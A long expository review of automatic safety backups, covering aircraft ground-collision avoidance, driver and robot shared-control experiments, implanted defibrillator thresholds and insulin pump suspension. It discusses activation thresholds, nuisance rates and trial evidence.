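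NASA has adapted the method for smaller aircraft in a software framework called the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban et al., 2025) describes a version for the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. The F-16 has one recovery manoeuvre, but this version continually predicts the paths of three: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It marks a path as unsafe if it comes within 50 feet of the ground. It takes control only when all three are marked unsafe, and then flies the one that stayed safe the longest. The aircraft pulls up, gives up speed to gain height, and settles into a climb it can sustain.

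Designers must also decide what the system does once the danger has passed. The F-16's system returns control to the pilot, which suits someone flying low on a mission. A private pilot who has just flown towards a mountain may still be disoriented, so LeClair and colleagues recommend that the autopilot keep climbing on its current heading until the pilot takes over. They advise against levelling off, because higher ground may lie ahead, and against completing a planned turn, because the aircraft might turn past the safe direction.

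### How the ranking of aims limits the threshold

The F-16's developers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, so they first had to find out how early a recovery could begin before pilots objected. Every allowance for error in the map, the sensors and the predicted path then had to fit within that limit, even if this left some collisions unprevented. If preventing collisions had ranked first, they could have added a generous allowance for every possible error, and the aircraft would often have pulled up early.

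By the 1990s, false warnings were the main weakness of ground-collision systems. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reports that pilots soon ignored the warnings or switched them off. In 1997, a joint US and Swedish team therefore tested when pilots thought a pull-up was due. Pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had felt when they pulled up, which helped the team identify pull-ups that had started earlier or later than the pilot intended.

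This team defined nuisance by time, whereas earlier researchers had used height above the ground. As Niedober and colleagues explain, pilots accepted a recovery if it used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when such a recovery would still miss the ground.

Those 1.5 seconds became the allowance for all errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted recovery. The equivalent height depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. The student's F-16 over Arizona fell at 900 feet a second or more, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to at least 1,350 feet. In a shallow descent towards flat ground at 10 feet a second, it corresponds to only 15 feet, so a map that is 15 feet too high would use up the whole allowance.

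### The time safety margin

The time safety margin is the time left in which a recovery can begin and still succeed. US military test teams use it to plan dives. *Time Safety Margin* (Gray, 2016), a handbook for the US Air Force, sets out the method. LeClair and colleagues report that test teams treat a margin of more than 8 seconds as routine, below 4 seconds as medium risk, and below 2.5 seconds as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, the teams require a well-tested and trusted automatic recovery system. The fighter system therefore takes over at about the point where test teams stop relying on a person to recover.

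The "high" band is meant to represent a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the ground, but LeClair and colleagues say that nobody has validated the bands statistically. The bands also apply to attentive crews who have planned the dive. LeClair and colleagues consider a margin of 4 to 10 seconds acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot who is unaware of the danger, based on a limited number of test flights. This is hard to reconcile with the fighter research, in which Niedober and colleagues hold that the 1.5-second limit applies to every aircraft because the definition of an aggressive recovery already allows for differences in manoeuvrability. The two proposals are also based on different criteria, since 1.5 seconds is when alert pilots begin to object and 4 to 10 seconds is when an unaware pilot probably needs help.

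Existing standards for terrain warnings rely largely on height. In cruise, the system must warn early enough for the pilot to react after 3 seconds and still clear the ground by 200 feet. Near an airport, the figures are 1 second and 100 feet. LeClair and colleagues converted these requirements into time safety margins by dividing the height buffer by the rate of descent and adding the reaction time:

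| Rate of descent | Margin in cruise | Margin near an airport |
|---|---|---|
| 250 feet a minute | 51 s | 25 s |
| 500 feet a minute | 27 s | 13 s |
| 2,000 feet a minute | 9 s | 4 s |
| 4,000 feet a minute | 6 s | 2.5 s |

In a gentle descent, the cruise rule requires a warning almost a minute before the pilot has to act, which is likely to be a nuisance. In a steep descent near an airport, the same kind of rule may leave too little time for an autopilot that pulls up gently, so no single height buffer would fix both problems.

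### Gentle recoveries and several ways out

Autopilots in light aircraft generally pull less than 2 g, compared with about 5 g in the F-16. In a shallow dive, an aircraft descending at speed w loses roughly

w²/(2(n − 1)g)

of height while it pulls up at n times the force of gravity. At 100 feet a second, a 5 g pull-up costs about 39 feet and a 2 g pull-up about 155 feet. The gentler recovery has to begin 116 feet higher, or 1.2 seconds earlier.

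The difference is much larger when the aircraft has to climb over something. Suppose a light aircraft is flying level at 100 knots towards a long ridge that rises 500 feet above it, and can climb at 600 feet a minute. It needs 50 seconds to climb high enough, ignoring any height it could gain by slowing down, and covers about 8,400 feet in that time. If it can turn instead, a quarter circle at 30 degrees of bank has a radius of about 1,530 feet, so the agent can wait until the ridge is about nine seconds away.

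LeClair and colleagues found in their flight tests that a system with several escape paths might need much less force than engineers had thought. This could lower costs, because the system could use autopilots that regulators have already certified. But if the agent waits until only the last of three paths remains and has predicted that path wrongly, it has no alternative.

### The Tulsa simulations

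Hook and colleagues, at the University of Tulsa, tested version 3.3 R1 of the NASA software for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They simulated a Cessna 172 over about 2,500 square miles of southern California, with flat land in the north and mountains in the south. Each run used a random position, speed, heading, wind, rate of climb or descent, and bank angle of up to 60 degrees. One autopilot then flew the aircraft towards the ground, and a second carried out the recovery if the safety system triggered one.

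The system activated in 49,804 of 64,493 runs. The aircraft still hit the ground in 771 of those 49,804 runs, giving a protection rate of 98.45 per cent. In one further run, the aircraft crashed without an activation, but the researchers discarded that run because the aircraft had started too close to the ground. They also excluded starting conditions that would have activated the system immediately, because they considered these an unfair test.

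Many of the crashes happened in the mountains at speeds close to a stall, where the aircraft had little ability to climb or turn. In recoveries, the aircraft survived 98.8 per cent of right turns, 97.7 per cent of straight climbs and 96.6 per cent of left turns. Left turns made up 15 per cent of the recoveries but about a third of the crashes.

Errors in the predicted paths may explain this. In a separate set of 645 trials, the predictions closely matched the paths the simulated aircraft flew in straight climbs, but they were less accurate in turns, especially to the left. In one left turn with a 30-knot wind, the aircraft strayed 200 feet beyond the permitted error. The monitor checks only the ground along the predicted path, so it can miss a hill beside that path.

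In most recoveries, however, the aircraft cleared the ground by more than the 50-foot buffer, so the system had acted earlier than its rule required. The margin tended to be larger over rising ground, which Hook and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that the predicted paths were lower than the real ones, which would make the system act too soon over steep ground. The simulated monitor also ran only once a second, and the wait between checks can use up two-thirds of the fighters' 1.5-second allowance. LeClair and colleagues say that updating once a second has historically been too slow to avoid nuisance.

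The test's assumptions matter more than chance, which with 771 crashes would change the failure rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers had tuned the predictions to match the simulated aircraft and its recovery autopilot, so the test can't show how well they would match a real Cessna. Every aircraft carried one 180-pound pilot and 120 pounds of fuel, although prediction errors were larger with heavier loads in the separate trials. The random conditions did not include errors in the aircraft's measured position, and steep banks close to the ground were far more common than in ordinary flying.

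The protection rate also counts every activation that did not end in a crash, even if the aircraft would have missed the ground anyway, so it isn't the same as the proportion of fatal accidents that the system would prevent. The simulations still revealed a weakness in left turns that engineers can correct.

### Replaying recorded flights

To measure how often the system would interrupt ordinary flying, which simulated emergencies can't show, Hook and colleagues ran the same software on recordings of real Cessna 172 flights near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021. The recordings came from ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their position and speed about once a second. The researchers split the recordings wherever more than 30 seconds of data were missing, which left 8,241 flight segments totaling 3,377 hours.

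The software would have activated at least once in 34 per cent of the segments, and 6,757 times in all, or twice per flight hour. The 4 per cent of segments with five or more activations accounted for over 40 per cent of the total. Many of these were training flights in which the pilot circled an airport and landed repeatedly, and the system would have activated at the same point on each circuit.

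An aircraft about to land looks much like one about to crash, so the software ignores threats within rectangles drawn around known runways. In the March recordings, this cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819 and the proportion of segments with an activation from 60 to 34 per cent. Most of the remaining activations happened just outside the rectangles.

Touch-and-go landings, in which a pilot lands and takes off again without stopping, were the most common cause of recoveries on training flights. The aircraft is low and still lining up with the runway as it approaches the rectangle, so a small deviation can trigger a recovery. Position errors added to the problem, as some recordings placed the aircraft beside the runway when it was almost certainly on it. An automatic climb or turn at that moment could itself be dangerous.

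Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of the nearest airstrip. This would prevent more nuisance activations but also remove protection from aircraft about to hit the ground short of the runway. It would also not help at airstrips missing from the database. One pilot in the recordings practised an emergency landing away from any known runway, and the system would have activated repeatedly during the take-off that followed. The researchers considered several activations on that flight warranted, even though the pilot was flying low on purpose.

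Bad data alone caused some activations. In one recording, the altitude twice dropped almost to zero within seconds. Such errors affected fewer than 1 per cent of the runs.

The recordings also lacked much of the data the software needs. The researchers estimated the bank angle from changes in the aircraft's direction and, without wind data, used ground speed as airspeed. They calculated values between broadcasts and smoothed the bank angle because it was particularly noisy. An aircraft's own instruments would probably give the software better data. The replay also continued along the recorded path after each activation, whereas a real recovery would have changed the rest of the flight.

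### The Blackbird flight tests

LeClair and colleagues judged the same family of software more favourably. Their company, Blackbird Aerospace, installed an earlier version, EVAA/MW 1.4, in a research aircraft with a commercially available autopilot and automatic throttle. Over 53 flights and 61.3 hours, they tested it in cruise, at 500 feet above the ground and around airports. It avoided the terrain when pilots recreated real accidents, and they described its operation as "low nuisance". They also found critical deficiencies in it.

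The certification plan does not give a nuisance rate, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference from the Tulsa result. At two unneeded activations an hour, the Blackbird team would have had about 120, and would have been very unlikely to call that rate low.

One reason was probably that Blackbird's test pilots flew a planned programme, while the Van Nuys recordings included many student flights with repeated landings. Blackbird's aircraft also had its own sensors, so the software didn't have to rely on an estimated bank angle or on broadcast positions that sometimes placed the aircraft off the runway.

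The two teams also counted nuisance activations differently. Hook and colleagues included every activation in their headline figure because all the recorded flights ended without a collision. In the Blackbird tests, pilots judged whether an activation was a nuisance, and they may have accepted some that the Tulsa count would include. The activations they did call nuisances all met the existing standard for terrain warnings. At a descent of 2,000 feet a minute in cruise, that standard allows a warning as much as 31.5 seconds before the last chance to recover.

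The software versions and aircraft differed too, which may matter most to anyone who wants to use the system. The newer version also acted early in the Tulsa simulations, which did not depend on broadcast data, so its high activation rate is unlikely to come only from poor recordings. Hook and colleagues conclude that it puts protection ahead of avoiding nuisance activations, the reverse of the F-16's priorities. Still, two activations an hour is probably more than a pilot with good instruments would experience away from a busy training airport.

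Flight tests can reveal problems with real sensors, controls and pilots that a simulation leaves out, but they cover too few hours to measure rare failures. Even if there had been no unneeded activations in Blackbird's 61.3 hours, the true rate could have been as high as one in 20 hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours, the goal LeClair and colleagues propose for cruise, would take about 3,000 hours without an unneeded activation. They therefore consider large random simulations necessary as well.

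The F-16 programme concentrated on recoveries. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the development team at Edwards Air Force Base completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, with the last flights over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada. At eleven recoveries an hour, these flights tested the manoeuvre far more thoroughly than ordinary flying could, but they give little evidence of how often the system would interrupt a normal mission. Even 1,600 consecutive successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 530.

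A further flight test could help explain why the Tulsa and Blackbird results differ. A Cessna could fly repeated touch-and-go landings while recording both its own sensor data and its ADS-B broadcasts. Running the same version of the software on both records would show how many activations come from the reconstructed data and how many from the system itself.

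## Experiments with drivers, pilots and patients

Flight tests show whether an aircraft can recover in time, but the pilots expect the recovery. Researchers study how people behave around a backup agent by changing when or how it intervenes and comparing what the participants do. Most of these experiments use a simulator and a few dozen volunteers. Heart specialists have also randomly assigned patients to different activation thresholds and counted the deaths in each group.

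### Warning the driver or acting for the driver

*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) used a moving driving simulator to compare three responses when the driver's intention did not fit the traffic: the car sounded a warning, acted by itself to avoid the accident, or did nothing. Warnings and automatic action both prevented accidents. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) made a similar comparison for drivers who might have misunderstood the traffic.

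Inagaki and Sheridan report that in these experiments, warnings were less effective than automatic action when drivers ignored them. Drivers accepted automatic braking more readily than a computer that blocked their steering. But the simulated computer never made errors in assessing the traffic or the driver, so the experiments didn't test whether drivers would still accept automatic braking after it had braked unnecessarily.

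Inagaki (2011) notes in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* that drivers sometimes prefer a system they can override, even though it may protect them less. Muslim and Itoh measured this difference in protection in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, using three simulator experiments on lane changes with 130 drivers in total. One system made the steering wheel nearly ten times as hard to turn, but a determined driver could still change lanes. Another disconnected the wheel and steered the car itself until the hazard had passed.

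In the first experiment, 24 drivers used each system. Neither system could detect some of the hazards, such as a car approaching fast from behind. Drivers collided in 39 of 96 hazardous drives with the stiff wheel and in 43 of 96 with automatic steering, so removing the override did not help when the monitor missed the danger. The drivers had assumed that the systems were completely reliable.

In the second experiment, the researchers extended detection to all the hazards and added a mixed system. This system stiffened the wheel by an amount that depended on the other car's position, and took over the steering only when that car was in the blind spot. There were four groups of ten drivers, and each driver faced four hazards.

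| Support | Collisions in 40 hazardous drives |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Stiff wheel, driver can override | 10 |
| Mixed system | 5 |
| Automatic steering, driver cannot override | 0 |

Drivers trusted the mixed system significantly more than the fully automatic one. With so few drives, the difference between five and ten collisions could easily be due to chance, but the difference between none and ten is less likely to be. The simulator probably exaggerated the danger of overriding the system, because its screens did not show the blind spot. On a real road, a driver who feels the wheel stiffen can look over their shoulder before steering against it.

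The third experiment followed 42 drivers through four weekly sessions. Without support, they collided in 77 of 168 hazardous drives. With the mixed system, they had 26 collisions after reading the manual, eight after practical training and none after a second round of training. Their trust in the system fell when they first used it, then recovered. Muslim and Itoh attribute the improvement to training, but no group repeated the drives without training, so some of the improvement may have come from meeting the same types of hazard again.

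### Pilots who use a different threshold

Pilots can also disregard a command because they judge the danger by a different rule. In an earlier experiment by Pritchett and Hansman, pilots approaching parallel runways did not follow the commands of a modified version of TCAS, the airliner collision-avoidance system, in 40 per cent of approaches. Aircraft lost their required separation more often in those cases. The pilots seemed to react when the other aircraft entered the forbidden strip between the approach paths, whereas the MIT rule described earlier keeps an escape open.

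Pritchett and Hansman then tested whether showing people the threshold would bring their reactions closer to it. Their 12 participants included three flying instructors and three students who had never flown, but no airline pilots. Each participant completed 36 runs, which combined three displays, three alert settings and four traffic situations. One display showed only the traffic, and the other two added either the forbidden strip or the MIT system's boundary. The alerts followed the strip rule, followed the MIT rule or were absent. Participants had to indicate when the other aircraft was blundering towards them, and could disagree with the alert.

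Without alerts, participants reacted significantly closer to whichever threshold the display showed. When alerts followed the strip rule, showing either threshold brought reactions significantly closer to the alert. When alerts followed the MIT rule, participants reacted most quickly if the display showed the MIT threshold, and their reactions differed most from the alert if it showed the strip threshold. Reactions varied so much that these last differences were not statistically significant.

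Displaying the threshold may therefore reduce disagreement without forcing the pilot to obey. But participants using the display still did not always react early enough to avoid a collision, and the MIT boundary changed shape with each update, which could distract a busy pilot. Pritchett and Hansman add that pilots who follow a command may have spent time checking it first. If so, the count of disobeyed commands understates how often pilots second-guess the system.

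### After a run of false alarms

A system that guards against rare dangers gives pilots few chances to see it work. Pritchett and Hansman argue that each unnecessary alert also reduces confidence in the next one. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured how false alarms affect responses by giving students a demanding laboratory task and varying the proportion of alarms that were true. About nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, so if a quarter were true, they responded to about a quarter. Most of the others responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

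In the earlier example of a rare danger, the agent detected 99 per cent of dangers, but only 9 per cent of its activations were needed. If it only gave warnings, and people responded to 9 per cent of them, they would respond to about 9 per cent of dangers. If it acted automatically, it would still act on 99 per cent. This calculation applies the laboratory result far outside the conditions the students faced, and people probably take a crash warning more seriously than an alarm in a laboratory task. Still, false alarms could cancel most of the benefit of a sensitive warning.

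Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared false alarms with misses in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. In a simulated flight task, 32 students had to keep a target aligned while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid that tended to miss failures made participants check the gauges more themselves. An aid that tended to give false alarms had this effect too, and also made participants respond less readily to its alarms, so it harmed their overall performance more. A designer who lowers a warning threshold to catch every danger may therefore lead people to ignore some alarms and to stop relying on the system when it is silent.

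### Steering with a safety filter

The automatic systems in these driving experiments mostly took over completely or not at all. A safety filter instead changes a person's command only as much as safety requires. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared a smooth filter of this kind with one that switches to full automatic control at the last moment. Both used the same learned monitor, so they differed only in how they intervened.

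The 83 participants drove in a realistic racing simulator for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their assigned condition, and five more without help. The smooth filter assisted 29 of them, the last-moment filter assisted another 29, and the remaining 25 had no assistance. All participants heard that they might receive assistance, which controlled for the effect of that belief.

Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures (collisions or departures from the track), significantly fewer than drivers without help. They also had fewer than drivers with the last-moment filter, but this difference was not significant. The smooth filter intervened for 30.3 per cent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 per cent for the last-moment filter, but its average change to the driver's commands was about 40 per cent smaller. Drivers also felt significantly more in control with it. Judged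 only by how often it intervened, the smooth filter would have wrongly seemed more intrusive.

Drivers using the smooth filter did not feel significantly less in control than unassisted drivers, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference. The simulator also stayed still, so drivers did not feel the jolts that an abrupt intervention would cause in a real car.

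*Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025) describes a test in which 66 participants with little practice used a joystick to guide a simulated robot through a maze, once with a filter and once without. No one collided while the filter was on. Participants also finished significantly faster with it, even after the researchers subtracted the time lost to collisions from the unassisted runs. They rated the robot as following their actions more accurately with the filter, although it had changed some of those actions.

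Part of the gain in speed came from bolder driving. One participant reported choosing a "more aggressive (and shorter) route" with the filter. People who used the filter first were slower when they later drove without it than people who started without it, despite having had more practice. This suggests that they had come to rely on the filter. There were signs of the same problem in the racing experiment. After the filters were removed, both assisted groups' lap times got worse while the unassisted group's continued to improve, but these differences were not significant.

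Inagaki argued in 2011 that drivers would be unlikely to rely too much on emergency braking, because they rarely see it work and it would free only a few seconds of their attention. That argument is weaker for a filter that intervenes during almost a third of a drive. Bolder routes are safe in a simulated maze, where the filter has exact information about every wall, but they are not safe for a real robot whose sensors can miss an obstacle.

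*Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) considers a walking robot whose operator can see obstacles that its sensors miss. In one trial, the researchers hung up ropes that the robot's laser scanner could not detect. The automatic controller's weight in the shared command dropped from 0.3 to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick, so that an operator who saw the ropes could steer around them. In the user study, participants felt they received much more assistance than with manual control, but the researchers found no significant improvement in safety.

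People can also feel less safe when their risk is about the same. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), participants rated one of the assistance methods as much less safe than direct control, although the two had about the same collision rate. They complained that the robot sometimes did not follow their commands and approached the goal in ways they did not want.

People also differ in how much help they want. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten people used six configurations to control a robot arm in virtual reality. One group preferred no assistance, and the other preferred the most assistance, in which the computer helped guide the arm and a safety filter checked the combined command. Versions that guided the arm without this filter received mixed ratings, and participants felt less in control when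 the guidance differed from what they intended.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied the reverse arrangement, in which the person is the backup. In their simulator, 24 drivers supervised a car whose automation would steer into the path of a motorcycle unless they intervened. The more the driver and the automation pulled the wheel against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. George and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence because all the drivers came from one university community. The finding fits the racing result, in which smaller corrections preserved the sense of control better than a complete takeover.

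### Three activation thresholds for a defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart through one or more wires. Its activation threshold consists of a heart rate and how long that rate must last. The recovery action is either a strong electric shock or antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small pulses that can interrupt a fast rhythm. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, doctors long believed that only a low rate threshold and a short wait would prevent sudden death, so they accepted more unneeded shocks.

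Moss and colleagues tested this belief in MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients who had never had the kind of dangerous rhythm the device treats to one of three programmes. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* describes the two new programmes as high-rate and delayed therapy. The table gives the wait before treatment in each programme.

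| Heart rate (beats a minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
| 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |

The researchers followed the patients for an average of 1.4 years. They counted inappropriate therapy (pacing or a shock for a rhythm that was not dangerous) and appropriate therapy (treatment of a rhythm the device was supposed to stop).

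| Programme | Patients | Had inappropriate therapy | Had appropriate therapy | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | 20% | 22% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | 500 | 4% | 9% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | 486 | 5% | 6% | 21 (4.3%) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports hazard ratios of 0.21 for inappropriate treatment and 0.45 for death with high-rate programming compared with conventional programming. The 95 per cent confidence interval for death ran from 0.24 to 0.85, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger than half. For delayed programming, the hazard ratio for death was 0.56, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.02, which just includes 1, the value for no effect.

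Patients with higher thresholds did not faint significantly more often than those with the conventional threshold, and fewer of them died, even though a higher threshold usually means more missed activations as well as fewer unneeded ones. The conventional threshold was evidently too low for these patients, even judged by survival alone.

The fall in appropriate therapy helps explain this. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* notes that ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, is generally fatal without treatment, but that ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the same chambers, varies widely and may stop by itself. A device that ends an episode of tachycardia has worked correctly but has not necessarily prevented a death. Under the conventional programme, the defibrillator treated many rhythms that would have ended if it had waited.

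It is less clear why fewer patients died. An earlier trial, MADIT II, linked inappropriate shocks to a doubled risk of death, and *Optimal Timing* suggests that shocks weaken the heart muscle, provoke new dangerous rhythms or cause blood clots. But most of the inappropriate therapy in MADIT-RIT was pacing. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* notes that conventional programming produced very high rates of unnecessary pacing at heart rates between 170 and 200 beats a minute. Pacing sometimes speeds up a rhythm, but the trial did not establish whether it caused the extra deaths.

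Other trials support a longer wait. ADVANCE III randomly assigned patients to devices that acted when either 18 of the last 24 intervals between heartbeats were short, or 30 of the last 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 intervals take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds. The longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting. In PREPARE, 9 per cent of patients with less aggressive settings received a shock in the first year, against 17 per cent of the comparison group. That group came from earlier trials rather than random assignment, so PREPARE is weaker evidence than ADVANCE III.

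### Programming guidance since the trials

Doctors changed the recommended defibrillator settings after the MADIT-RIT trial. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, an analysis of a Japanese registry, describes the earlier settings, which typically started treatment at 150 to 170 beats a minute, with a faster zone starting at 185 to 200. The new recommendation was to start the fast zone at 200 to 250. Between 170 and that limit, the device should wait 60 seconds before treating or only record the rhythm.

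A 2015 international consensus statement led by the Heart Rhythm Society recommends settings between those of the trial's programmes. For patients who have not had a dangerous rhythm, it recommends starting treatment at a rate between 185 and 200 beats per minute, after the rhythm has lasted 6 to 12 seconds or 30 beats. If a patient has had a slower dangerous rhythm, doctors can set the threshold at least 10 beats per minute below the known rate of that rhythm, because the best threshold for most patients would miss it.

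The right setting also depends on the sensors. A single-chamber defibrillator senses only the lower part of the heart, while a dual-chamber device also senses the upper part, which helps it recognise harmless fast rhythms. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* re-examined the shocks in a trial called OPTION. Counting only shocks at 200 beats per minute or more, instead of 170 or more, significantly reduced the proportion of single-chamber patients with inappropriate shocks but made no difference for dual-chamber patients. MADIT-RIT did not include single-chamber devices, so OPTION extends its result to them, but only by recounting past shocks, not by testing a new threshold.

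Many patients still have devices that doctors programmed before these trials. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that these patients far outnumber those who receive a new device each year. They benefit from a better threshold only if a clinic changes their device's settings.

About 7 per cent of patients with implanted defibrillators that use modern programming receive an inappropriate shock within four years, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*. The paper proposes asking the patient to confirm through a phone app whether treatment is needed. This would work something like the cancel button on the defibrillator vest. It could prevent treatment of a rhythm that a conscious patient tolerates well, but the device would still have to act alone if the patient fainted.

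### An insulin pump that stops itself

An insulin pump delivers a small continuous dose to a person with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose until the person becomes confused or unconscious, and a sleeping person may not hear an alarm. *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes pumps that stop the continuous dose for up to two hours if a sensor detects low glucose and the user does not respond to the alarm.

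The ASPIRE In-Home trial, which Bergenstal and colleagues published in 2013, randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes and a history of low glucose at night to two groups. Both groups wore an insulin pump and a glucose sensor for three months, but only one group's pumps could stop insulin automatically when glucose fell to a threshold, initially set at 70 mg/dL. Like the driving simulator experiments, the trial compared automatic action with reliance on the patient's own response, but it took place at home.

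The group with automatic suspension had 1.5 night-time episodes of low glucose a week, compared with 2.2 in the other group. A measure that combines how far glucose fell with how long it stayed low was 37.5 per cent smaller in the suspension group. Four people in the comparison group and nobody in the suspension group had severe episodes, but four is too few to establish a difference by itself. Average glucose control did not worsen over the three months. Glucose averaged about 93 mg/dL after the 1,438 night-time suspensions that lasted the full two hours, so the pause did not usually push it too high.

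ASPIRE did not compare different thresholds, so it can't show whether 70 mg/dL was the best choice. A sensitive threshold is easier to justify for an insulin pump than for a defibrillator, because an unneeded pause in insulin may raise glucose for a while, whereas an unneeded shock is painful and can be dangerous.

Later pumps act on a glucose forecast. The MiniMed 640G suspends insulin when glucose is within 70 mg/dL of the user's low limit and the pump predicts that it will be within 20 mg/dL of that limit in 30 minutes. If the limit is 60 and glucose is 120 and falling by 1.5 a minute, the forecast is 75, so the pump stops immediately, 40 minutes before glucose would reach the limit. Stopping early helps because insulin already in the body keeps working after the pump stops.

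### What carries over to cockpits and factories

People who use a backup agent usually differ from those who don't. Buyers of cars with automatic braking may be more careful drivers, and their cars often have other new features. MADIT II's link between shocks and death has a similar weakness, because patients with more irregular heart rhythms receive more inappropriate shocks and may also be more likely to die for other reasons. Random assignment leaves such differences to chance, and in a large trial they are small on average.

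Randomising the threshold also keeps everything else about the agent the same. All the patients in MADIT-RIT had an operation, a device and regular check-ups, so none of these can explain the difference in deaths. By contrast, *Fear of hypoglycemia and sleep in children with type 1 diabetes* reports a trial in which children used two systems for five weeks each, in random order. One system had a pump with predictive suspension and its own sensor, and the other had the same pump with a separate sensor, so a difference between them could come from the suspension or the sensor.

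MADIT-RIT's main lesson, that a threshold experts set low out of caution can do more harm than a higher one, applies to other agents too. But the size and direction of the effect may not carry over. A patient whose heart has stopped pumping loses consciousness within seconds and can't correct the rhythm anyway, so the trial measured the effect of the device almost alone. A pilot or machine operator can often act first, and changing the threshold changes what they do. An agent that waits longer gives a pilot more chance to recover unaided, and one that intervenes often may lead people to rely on it, as in the maze experiment, or to switch it off in irritation, which patients can't do with an implanted defibrillator. The risk of waiting also differs, since a fast heart rhythm may end by itself but an aircraft in a dive will hit the ground unless the pilot or the agent pulls up.

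Deaths are also too rare in most other settings for a trial like MADIT-RIT, which recorded 71 deaths among 1,500 patients. Suppose light aircraft had one fatal ground collision every 100,000 flight hours, and a new threshold halved that rate. A trial would need about 65 fatal collisions, and therefore nearly nine million flight hours, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

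## Service records of fighter aircraft and cars

When accidents are too rare for a trial, researchers rely on records of ordinary use. Fighter aircraft record their flights, so investigators can reconstruct a near-crash and judge whether the backup agent prevented a crash. However, they have no matching fleet without the agent for comparison. Researchers can compare crash rates in millions of cars with and without automatic braking, but they seldom know which crashes the braking prevented.

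### How many aircraft and pilots Auto GCAS has saved

An undated Lockheed Martin page gives the highest count for the F-16, with 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved since late 2014, presumably because one aircraft was a two-seater. The page describes work in 2019 and 2020 as still to come, so the company has evidently updated the count without revising the rest of the text. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) also gave a count of 12 F-16s that April, so Lockheed Martin's count probably dates from about 2022 or later.

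The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. This may be an older F-16 count, or it may include another type of aircraft. The laboratory had counted ten F-16s and 11 pilots saved by July 2020, and adding an F-22 and its pilot, saved by the system over Alaska that June, would give 11 and 12.

The F-35 received the system in 2019. Asia Times reported that it had made no saves by July 2020, when 92 per cent of American F-35As had the software. In 2022, Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* described the F-22 recovery as the only such save of a stealth fighter that was completely confirmed, so the F-35 still had no completely confirmed save.

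The lack of saves by April 2022 is not strong evidence against the system. The head of the F-35 programme had estimated that installing it by 2019, about five years early, would prevent the loss of three aircraft, according to *F-35 Tests Out Tech that Keeps Pilots from Crashing Into the Ground* (2018). At that rate, the chance of no saves by April 2022 was nearly one in five. The programme also expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's service life.

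### How investigators confirm a save

When the student's F-16 pulled out of its dive over Arizona, his instructor could not tell whether the student or the system had recovered it. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that they found out after landing from a recording of the head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the pilot.

Two other F-16 pilots blacked out over Nevada in January and July 2020. Both woke during the automatic pull-up and helped with the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that it credited the system because the pilots' own actions would have come too late. A confirmed save therefore depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system, even when the recording clearly shows what the system did.

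This judgement is harder for the F-22, whose system treats a minimum altitude set by the pilot as a fixed floor instead of following the terrain. Lockheed Martin had too little data from this system for the analysis it normally does on F-16 activations. The Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin counts one, following a separate Defense Department review of incident reports and pilot interviews.

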